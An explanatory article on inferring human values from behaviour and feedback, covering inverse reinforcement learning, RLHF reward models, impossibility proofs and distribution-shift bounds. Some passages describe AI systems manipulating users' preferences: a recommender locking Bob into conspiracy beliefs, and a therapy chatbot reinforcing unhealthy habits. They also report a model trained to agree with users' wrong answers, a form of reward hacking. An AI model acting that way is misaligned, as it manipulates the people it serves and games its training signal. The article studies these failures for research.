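# Learning human values from behaviour, and the risk of fixing them to a narrow sample

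## How a system infers values from behaviour, and how those values can become fixed

Value learning means giving an AI system its goals by inferring what people want from their choices, actions or feedback. Engineers use it because they can seldom write down everything that matters in a task, but most people can say which of two results they prefer. The inference always rests on a sample of certain people in certain situations at a certain time, so the inferred values may fit badly when the system later serves other people in other situations. A system with enough influence over what people see and do may also make those values hard to change.

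OpenAI built InstructGPT, a set of language models, shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired 40 contractors using a screening test, then used their judgements to train GPT-3, which had only continued a text, to follow instructions. The prompts were mostly in English, and most came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a web page. The team left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products. According to the paper, the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in any wider sense.

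Suppose a company fitted an assistant this way in one year, and people all over the world kept using it for a decade. It would still answer questions about diet, marriage and war according to what a few dozen people liked that year.

### From actions to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) classes it as a "bottom-up" method, in contrast to "top-down" methods, where the designer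 picks a moral theory and programs it in.

A made-up case shows the steps. A cyclist can reach work by a main road in 20 minutes or through a park in 25. She takes the park on dry days and the road on wet ones. The hypothesis that she cares only about time predicts the road every day, so it does poorly. The hypothesis that traffic bothers her as much as 8 extra minutes, and mud as much as 10, does well: on a dry day the road costs her 28 and the park 25, and on a wet day the park costs 35. The program keeps the hypothesis that makes her recorded choices most probable and can then predict what she would do if the city closed the park. (Traffic at 9 minutes and mud at 12 would explain her choices just as well.)

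Real people are less consistent than this cyclist, so the program has to allow for mistakes. It usually does this with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The rule makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the value the person expects from the choice and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The rule accounts only for random mistakes, so a program that relies on it will treat a systematic one, such as a standing tendency to overrate small risks, as a preference.

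How the program uses the reward function matters as much as how it finds it. Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning a function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system can pursue it more capably than people could. An imitator mostly stays close to things people have done, but a system that optimises the function harder than any person could will eventually reach situations in which nobody has shown it a choice, where it must rely on the function alone.

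In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes keeping the machine uncertain about what people want. In his "assistance games", a robot starts with a range of guesses about a person's preferences and revises them as the two interact. Under the model's assumptions, a robot that remains uncertain has no reason to resist being switched off, because the person's wish to switch it off is evidence about what she wants.

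### From comparisons to a reward model

Chatbot makers mostly use another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters compare finished answers, so nobody has to infer goals from a person's general behaviour. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers in that set. The feedback stage then had four steps.

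The model produces several answers to the same prompt. A rater ranks them, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used such rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts without any human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to write answers that score highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well.

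A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 75% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75%, and 1.39 if it was 25%.

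The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging or when. Suppose that three raters in four prefer answer A and the fourth firmly prefers B. The best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is 1.1, the same as for a single undecided rater who picked A three times out of four. The model therefore doesn't record whether people disagree or one person is undecided, and training against it pushes the assistant towards A for everybody. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to this, saying that current fine-tuning methods treat preferences as if they were "homogeneous and static".

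The method makes models more useful. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

Both routes produce a preference model, a fitted function that predicts which of two options a person or group would choose. A reward model's scores are used to train another system, so an error in the scores affects how that system behaves.

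### New situations, new people, later times

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model was fitted to differ from the cases it is used on. For learned values, it helps to distinguish three kinds of shift because they need different tests and repairs.

The most familiar problem is that a system meets situations its training data rarely covered. Nearly half of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model were requests for some kind of writing, and under 2% were requests to extract information from a text. A reward model fitted to such a mixture may score responses to an unusual request in ways that even the raters who trained it would disagree with.

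With new people, the request may be ordinary and the judge different. A joke about religion can get a high score from one group of raters and offend most readers somewhere else. More data from the same raters will not help with that, however much of it there is. (Who the raters usually are is a matter for surveys.)

A model of people's values can become inaccurate over time even if the people and their requests stay the same, because people change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) treats changing preferences as a distinct kind of distribution shift and finds that most current systems, including ones their makers describe as adaptive, do not track it. Such change is called preference drift, whatever its cause, and induced preference change when the AI system itself causes it.

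OpenAI's checks on InstructGPT show how unevenly developers test whether learned values hold for new situations, new people and later times. The team evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training, which was a mild test of new situations. As a mild test of new people, it also asked contractors who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had. The paper calls for more work on broader groups of users. Nobody went back to the same contractors a year or two later to check whether their preferences had changed.

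How much any of this matters depends on how well the fitted sample covers the cases that are important in use. Designers can in principle sample a wider range of situations and people at the start, but they cannot sample the future. *What is ambitious value learning?* tries to avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data, including data from placing a person in any simulated environment with false memories of her life so far. A reader commented that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values. The author conceded that, if so, the search for one true set of human values may be doomed from the start.

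### Outdated targets and lock-in

A learned model that no longer matches what people want may still be easy to put right. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a simple formula for an assistant that keeps a running estimate M of its user's values V:

M(next) = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

The learning rate λ sets how far the estimate moves towards the user's position at each update. Suppose the user's position on some question jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. With λ = 0.1, the estimate reaches 0.65 after ten updates and 0.96 after thirty. With λ = 0.01, it reaches only 0.10 after ten, and the assistant keeps acting on the user's old position for a long time. The estimate is then an outdated target, meaning a learned preference model that has stopped matching people's preferences but could still be corrected. New evidence will correct it,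 faster when λ is larger.

Lock-in is a state in which values fitted earlier stay in force and later disagreement no longer changes them. This can happen to one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, whom a recommender system can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a believer who wants more of the material, but if it stops, he returns to his former outlook and wants none. Suppose the system learns Bob's preferences while he believes and judges every later moment by them. Its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely, because as a believer he wants to be shown them even if he stops believing. This continued exposure prevents him from returning to his former outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A system optimising a person's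 earlier preferences acts to keep or restore them.

The same thing can happen with ordinary subjects. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie approves of at a time when he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. It then keeps encouraging those habits, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

Asking Bob again does not help, as it would if the system's target were merely outdated. He is still a believer and will say that the system is serving him well, because the system has prevented the disagreement that would have corrected it.

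Collective lock-in is the same problem across a population. People take up views from the AI systems they use, developers train the next systems on what those people write and choose, and the loop continues until one set of beliefs or values dominates and persists. This can happen even if no individual user is locked in and no system was built to resist change. Tomašev and colleagues include AI's influence on people in their model by letting the assistant's estimate influence the user as well, and they describe lock-in as a risk for groups as much as for individuals.

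### Where the worry comes from

The idea that technology can fix values in place is older than machine learning. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace it to writers such as Langdon Winner, who in 1980 described the low bridges that Robert Moses had built in New York. The bridges limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces, and they remained whether or not later New Yorkers shared his outlook. Gabriel and Ghazavi see the same concern in debates about algorithmic bias, where a model trained on past decisions reproduces the prejudices in those decisions.

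The grander sense of "value lock-in" comes from discussions of the far future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) uses "the Value Lock-In view" for the belief that people will soon invent a technology that lets those then alive maintain their values indefinitely and so steer the rest of civilisation. He associates this view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that technology to be AI more capable than humans. He had set out the paper's ideas in a 2019 blog post and does not claim they are original. He himself thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time in history. *What is lock-in?* quotes a less demanding definition from Lukas Finnveden, on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, whether or not anyone intends it to.

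MacAskill argues that lock-in can happen even if nobody gets the values wrong. If people aligned a superintelligent system perfectly with their preferences, those preferences would determine what happened afterwards, including any that their grandchildren would have been ashamed of.

Taking an engineering perspective, Russell sees two problems in the "plasticity of human preferences". The philosophical problem is how a machine should decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time. The practical problem is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to aligning any system to a snapshot of a person's preferences, which may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

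Frequent retraining is a strong safeguard against an outdated target, provided that developers collect new judgements and do not reuse the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues note that they can repeat the collection of comparisons and the training as many times as they like, and OpenAI has long since replaced InstructGPT with a series of successors. An assistant that runs for a decade on one year's judgements is still hypothetical. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, also leaves room for revision by defining value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Retraining is a weaker safeguard against lock-in, because the people who supply the new judgements may by then have been living with the old system for years.

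## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

New judgements can correct a learned model only if they reveal what people value. But choices also depend on habits, false beliefs and lapses, which a program that has data only on choices must separate from values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough to do this on its own.

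### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. Her reward function R represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p contains all her rationality and biases, and turns a reward function into behaviour. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so π = p(R). A program that observes π therefore has one known quantity and two unknowns, p and R. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by assuming a planner in advance, usually Boltzmann rationality, and solving for R.

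Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that outputs the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives. This pair predicts every action correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a further premise.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Suppose that she faces only two decisions, and chooses to buy nicotine patches at the chemist's and to smoke after dinner. Most people would say that she wants to quit and gives in to temptation in the evening. The first three rows below apply to her Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" explanations, which can be built for any behaviour. The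 last two rows give the ordinary explanation and its reverse.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a system maximising that reward would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all actions score the same |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for buying patches and for smoking, 0 otherwise | Buy the patches, give her a cigarette |
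| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for buying patches and for smoking, 0 otherwise | Leave the patches, withhold the cigarette |
| Ordinary | Takes the best action at the chemist's and the worst after dinner | 1 for buying patches and for not smoking, 0 otherwise | Buy the patches, withhold the cigarette |
| Ordinary, reversed | Takes the worst action at the chemist's and the best after dinner | −1 for buying patches and for not smoking, 0 otherwise | Leave the patches, give her a cigarette |

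All five explanations predict that she will buy patches and smoke, so watching her for more evenings will not count against any of them. Yet the last four together cover every combination of actions a system could take on her behalf.

### The bound on regret

A cautious system might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. The policy's regret is the value the best policy would have obtained for her, minus the value the system's policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. They apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved about corrupted reward signals.

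This is because R and its opposite, −R, both fit her behaviour. Whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets always add up to the difference between the best and worst results under R. At least one of them must be half of that difference or more. In the smoker's case, rewards run from −1 to 1, so choosing wrongly on both decisions can produce a regret of 4. A system that tosses a coin for each decision has an expected regret of at most 2, which is half of that, and no amount of watching her would let a system guarantee a lower one.

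This result concerns what can be guaranteed for every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, regardless of how likely they are. The natural response is therefore to rule out the absurd ones by some general principle.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

The obvious principle is Occam's razor, which favours the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Many impossibility results of this type no longer apply once we treat shorter programs as more likely.

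A preference for short programs does not rule out the three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. In any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs consist of that program and a line or two of extra code, such as an instruction to return 0 or to search for the highest-scoring action, so they are about as short as any pair can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so a preference for short programs can't separate a reward function from its opposite either.

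The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include many details like that. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the acceptable explanation is longer is a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation, and such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

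Other measures of simplicity do not seem to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still count as simple when running time is measured as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude those three pairs, but others could be constructed to split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the program is given the person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. This makes the result stronger, since a real program has much less information. The second is that the programming language is "reasonable". The length of a program depends on the language, and somebody could design one in which the right explanation of the smoker is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language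 reasonable if a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both, add little to a program's length. They rely on intuition for how little, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. A language designed to favour the right explanation would have little practical use, though, because its designer would need to know that explanation first.

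### What this means for a narrow sample

More data can still settle a great deal once the planner is fixed. Further rides would show more exactly how much the cyclist in the earlier example minds traffic, but only because the program assumes that she tends to pick the route she prefers. If that assumption is wrong, a bigger sample makes the wrong answer more precise. Suppose that confident prose sways every rater a company hires. Hiring ten times as many raters will then measure the pull of confident prose very accurately, and the reward model will still score it as something people value. (Errors that come from leaving out people or situations are a separate matter, and wider sampling can reduce those.)

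A system also applies its assumption about rationality in settings where nobody has checked it. The assumption may be roughly true of shoppers choosing between two familiar brands of coffee, but a system that applied it to people choosing a pension would take their failure to switch plans as a sign that they like the one they have. The assumption may also come from a narrow group. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a developer who decides what counts as a mistake may be building in the judgement of one culture.

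Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader proposed that an AI system first learn how a person wants her life to go, and then infer her values only from lives of that kind. The post's author replied that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want to live. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind, and possibly good enough, but that it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some might have been better off listening to the machine's arguments.

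This ambiguity could also contribute to lock-in. Suppose the smoker decides some years later that she enjoys smoking after all, and stops buying patches. A system can explain this by revising the reward function it attributes to her, or by keeping the old one and concluding that her self-control has got worse. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but under the second the system keeps withholding cigarettes because it assumes she "really" wants to quit. Even a system that stays uncertain about the reward can learn from her objections only by assuming some planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann draw the related conclusion that if a person is less than fully rational, a system that has her reward function exactly right can score higher by taking decisions away from her.

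### Building in assumptions about mistakes

One reply is to tell the program which mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. If both rewards are 30 days later, the preference reverses, because $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23. The same person therefore plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

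In Evans and colleagues' test, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Over three episodes she goes twice to a doughnut shop and once to a vegetarian café, taking a detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. A program without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their program interprets the detour as a way of avoiding temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When they showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% agreed that she prefers the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Onlookers may also be wrong about what somebody wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

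The program can find only the mistakes on its list, and choosing the wrong one can be worse than choosing none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a helpful system might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

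Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards, and gave them various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. A neural network learned how each kind of person plans, and the program used this to infer the rewards. The team measured how much of the available reward a system would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67% on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 80%. Learning the planner gave about 90% when the program was first given 7,000 examples with known rewards, and about 86% when it was given none but started from a planner trained to be nearly optimal.

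Without that starting point, the figure fell to about 3%. Yet this version was the best at predicting what an unbiased person would do in new grids, getting 72% of actions right against 64% for the version with the starting point. It predicted behaviour well but learned almost nothing about values, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead one to expect. The successful versions assumed that people are close to rational, or that the researchers already know what people want in some tasks. They also assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. No real people took part in the experiments. The neural network was also a poor planner, and Shah and colleagues judge that this reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

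Biases can even help a program learn what a person values, if the program models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the program can't tell from her path which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the program can infer her preference.

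Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" rather than concluding that the task is hopeless. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, and about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree.

Such assumptions might come from how a person reaches a decision internally. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could read her thought process could tell them apart, but only by assuming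 that a quantity that looks like "chance of winning" really plays that role in her thinking.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people behave will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or large error in the inferred reward.

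Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour affect the inferred rewards. They cover the three most common models of behaviour, which include perfect and Boltzmann rationality. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where both rank all possible policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Most pairs lie near 0.5. Some errors are harmless. A program that correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality and is wrong only about β, the person's reliability, still gets the ranking right, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards.

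An error in the discount factor γ is more serious. The standard models multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 can go straight to her destination for a reward of 10, or make a detour that gives 0 on the first leg and 10 on the second. The detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she goes straight. If the detour instead gives 900 on the first leg and −990 on the second, it is worth 900 − 0.9 × 990, which is also 9. She therefore behaves exactly as before, and observing her cannot distinguish the two reward functions. At γ = 0.89, however, the detour is worth 8.9 under the first reward function and 18.9 under the second, so only the second makes it the better route. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in γ, however small, can lead to a badly wrong reward function under all three models. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

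The same happens when a program is wrong about the results of actions. In a case adapted from one of theirs, a person walks on ice. When she tries to step right, she is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each landing. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal landing. Both average 1, so she heads right under either. On dry ground, where she lands where she means to, stepping right gives a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

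Learning on ice and acting on dry ground is also a distribution shift. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that nobody can guarantee that a learned reward function will stay accurate after such a shift, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person. If actions have different effects in even one situation, reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as the scale for comparing them allows.

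These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if it is as contrived as the example with a payment of 900 followed by a penalty of 990. Skalse and Abate suggest that the program's answer may be close to the truth with high probability if people's real reward functions are simple, the program is biased towards simple ones, and the model of behaviour is robust for simple reward functions. A bias towards simplicity may therefore help when the discount factor is slightly wrong, but it cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite when the planner is unknown. Skalse and Abate advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examining what it has learned. They also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in practice when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller ones as the model improved.

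## Proofs about preference models fitted to a partial sample

Developers fit a preference model to a small sample of the choices people would make, so another group of proofs concerns how wrong a model that does well on its sample can be elsewhere. Most of these proofs assume that choices reveal values through a known formula such as Bradley–Terry's, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann questioned.

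### From error in training to error in use

Sort the cases a preference model handles into types. Let p(x) be the share of type x in the training data, q(x) its share in use, and e(x) the model's error rate on that type. Then

error in training = sum of p(x) × e(x)

error in use = sum of q(x) × e(x) = sum of (q(x) / p(x)) × p(x) × e(x)

Let W be the largest of the ratios q(x) / p(x). Putting W in place of every ratio can only make the last sum bigger, so

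error in use ≤ W × error in training

Suppose that questions about bereavement make up 0.5% of a reward model's training data, and that the model always picks the worse answer on those questions and the better answer on all others. Its training error is 0.5%. A counselling service then adopts the assistant, and bereavement makes up 20% of its requests. W is 20 / 0.5 = 40, and the error in use is 20%, which equals the bound of 40 × 0.5%. The model would still be 99.5% accurate on new test data with the original mix of questions.

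If the training data contain no cases of some type, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) has a related result for a developer who chooses which stored examples people label. If the stored examples leave out a feature that the best policy relies on, the developer cannot recover that policy from the labels alone, whichever examples they choose.

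The 20% bound is a ceiling, and a model's actual error can be much lower. If a second model had the same 0.5% training error but spread its mistakes evenly over all types of request, it would have the same ceiling, yet its error at the counselling service would still be 0.5%. The proof therefore shows that error can rise when the mix of cases changes, but only tests of real reward models on unfamiliar cases can show how often this happens.

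Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They replace W with a coverage coefficient C, the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data, and multiply it by the square root of the reward model's average squared error in training. In the bereavement case, C is 2.94 and the square root of the average squared error is 0.071, which gives a ceiling of 0.208, slightly above the true 0.20. Because C is based on an average, one very rare type raises it less than it raises W. For example, a type that makes up one case in a million in training and one in a thousand in use raises W to 1,000, but on its own it raises C only to about 1.4.

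Tang and colleagues also split C into a part for the prompts and a part for the answers, and show that C is at most their product. If the change in prompts contributes a factor of 3 and the change in answers a factor of 4, errors may grow twelvefold. The split is useful because developers can reduce the prompt part by collecting prompts more like those in use, and the answer part by asking people to compare answers more like those the trained model writes.

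This ceiling would be hard to calculate for a real system because the training error in the formula is the distance from people's true reward function, and Tang and colleagues point out that comparisons don't normally reveal it. More data will not help with coverage. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives a bound that falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it, but the proof assumes that the training data already cover nearly all the relevant features.

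### Training against the model changes the cases

Feedback training itself changes the mix of cases, as an outside event did at the counselling service. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this happens. The reward model's data come from the starting language model, but every update moves the language model further from that starting point and towards answers with high scores, some of which are mistaken.

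Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case in which a small average error leads to a very bad result. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × score), where s is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 1% of the time. Good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model scores good answers correctly and bad ones as +1. Its average squared error on the starting model's answers is only 0.04, because bad answers are rare. After training at strength 2, the language model gives a bad answer 7% of the time. This rises to 60% at strength 5 and almost 100% at strength 10.

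Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general bound on regret, the value lost compared with training on the true scores. Regret is at most the product of s/2, the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled answers, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a model that training might produce to its probability among the labelled answers. This factor can be enormous even when the variance is tiny, as happens here.

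They illustrate this with Qwen, an open language model, which answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer. They limited it to two possible replies, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the effect of training exactly. Training Qwen against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. They then corrected the judge's scores on 256 answers sampled from the original model, but the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and the judge's scores on correct answers needed little correction. When about half of the 256 answers were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

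A developer therefore needs labels on the answers the model might give after training, including those it rarely gives now. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' simple case, where the model gives bad answers 1% of the time, labelling ordinary answers takes about a hundred times as many labels as labelling the best possible selection of answers. The proof assumes that each label corrects the score of only one answer. A real reward model also learns about similar answers, so the difference may be smaller. Their method for choosing answers assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, and they say that usually nobody can verify this.

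Accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to training for another reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a language model much more slowly than a less accurate one. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer in each pair has the higher score. A reward model that gives all the likely answers nearly the same score may order every pair correctly and still provide very little training signal.

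### Stray labels and near-unanimous choices

Chance is also a problem for rare cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater comparing two answers whose true scores differ by 1 picks the worse one about 27% of the time. These errors average out over hundreds of comparisons, but an answer compared only once may win by luck.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that one such label can mislead several common training methods. These include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They construct a choice among three options, each worth between 0 and 1, in which the data cover the best option well and a bad one hardly at all. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy is worth at least 0.15 less than the best one available. In a second construction, the rarely sampled option is good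 but loses by chance, and training worsens a policy that was already the best available. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model prevents neither failure. The 10% figure applies to cases constructed for the proof and does not estimate how often real training goes wrong.

Even accurate data can leave a model unstable about comparisons nobody made. Suppose two strong chess players each beat the same beginner nearly every time. Their results against her say little about which of them would win a match, but the Bradley–Terry model draws a firm conclusion. Differences between scores add up, so odds multiply:

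odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

Suppose raters prefer B to C 2% of the time, which is odds of 0.0204. If they prefer A to B in 980 of 1,000 comparisons, the odds are 49, the product of the two odds is 1, and the model predicts an even split between A and C. If they prefer A to B in 999 of 1,000 comparisons, the odds are 999, the product is 20.4, and the model predicts that 95% will choose A over C.

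*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that this happens in any model of pairwise choice that depends smoothly on differences between scores. (The paper's own example uses 99.99% instead of 99.9%, and its result is printed as 0.95, although the formula gives 0.995.) When the shares are near 99% and 2%, a small change in the first changes the prediction for the unseen pair more than twenty times as much. Developers have to accept this instability or deliberately record strong preferences as weaker than they are. Fitting a model to whole rankings of three or more options reduces the problem. OpenAI's contractors gave such rankings for InstructGPT, but the company split them into pairs.

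Xu and Kankanhalli also tested this on a language model by training Meta's Llama-3-8B on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. After comparatively small changes in the data, the trained model went from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always doing so. Some of these swings came where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that biases already in Llama or difficulties in training may explain this. The theory also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

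### Hidden context and the Borda count

The cases so far assume one true reward function. When raters disagree, the model must combine their judgements by some rule, even if its designers never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the standard she was told to apply, a lapse of attention or the date. A reward model trained on several years of comparisons without their dates will blend earlier opinions with later ones.

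They imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the 80% of users who are well off, the information is a slight nuisance, worth −1, and for the rest it is worth +10. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it if the aim is the greatest average benefit. But users prefer to omit it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

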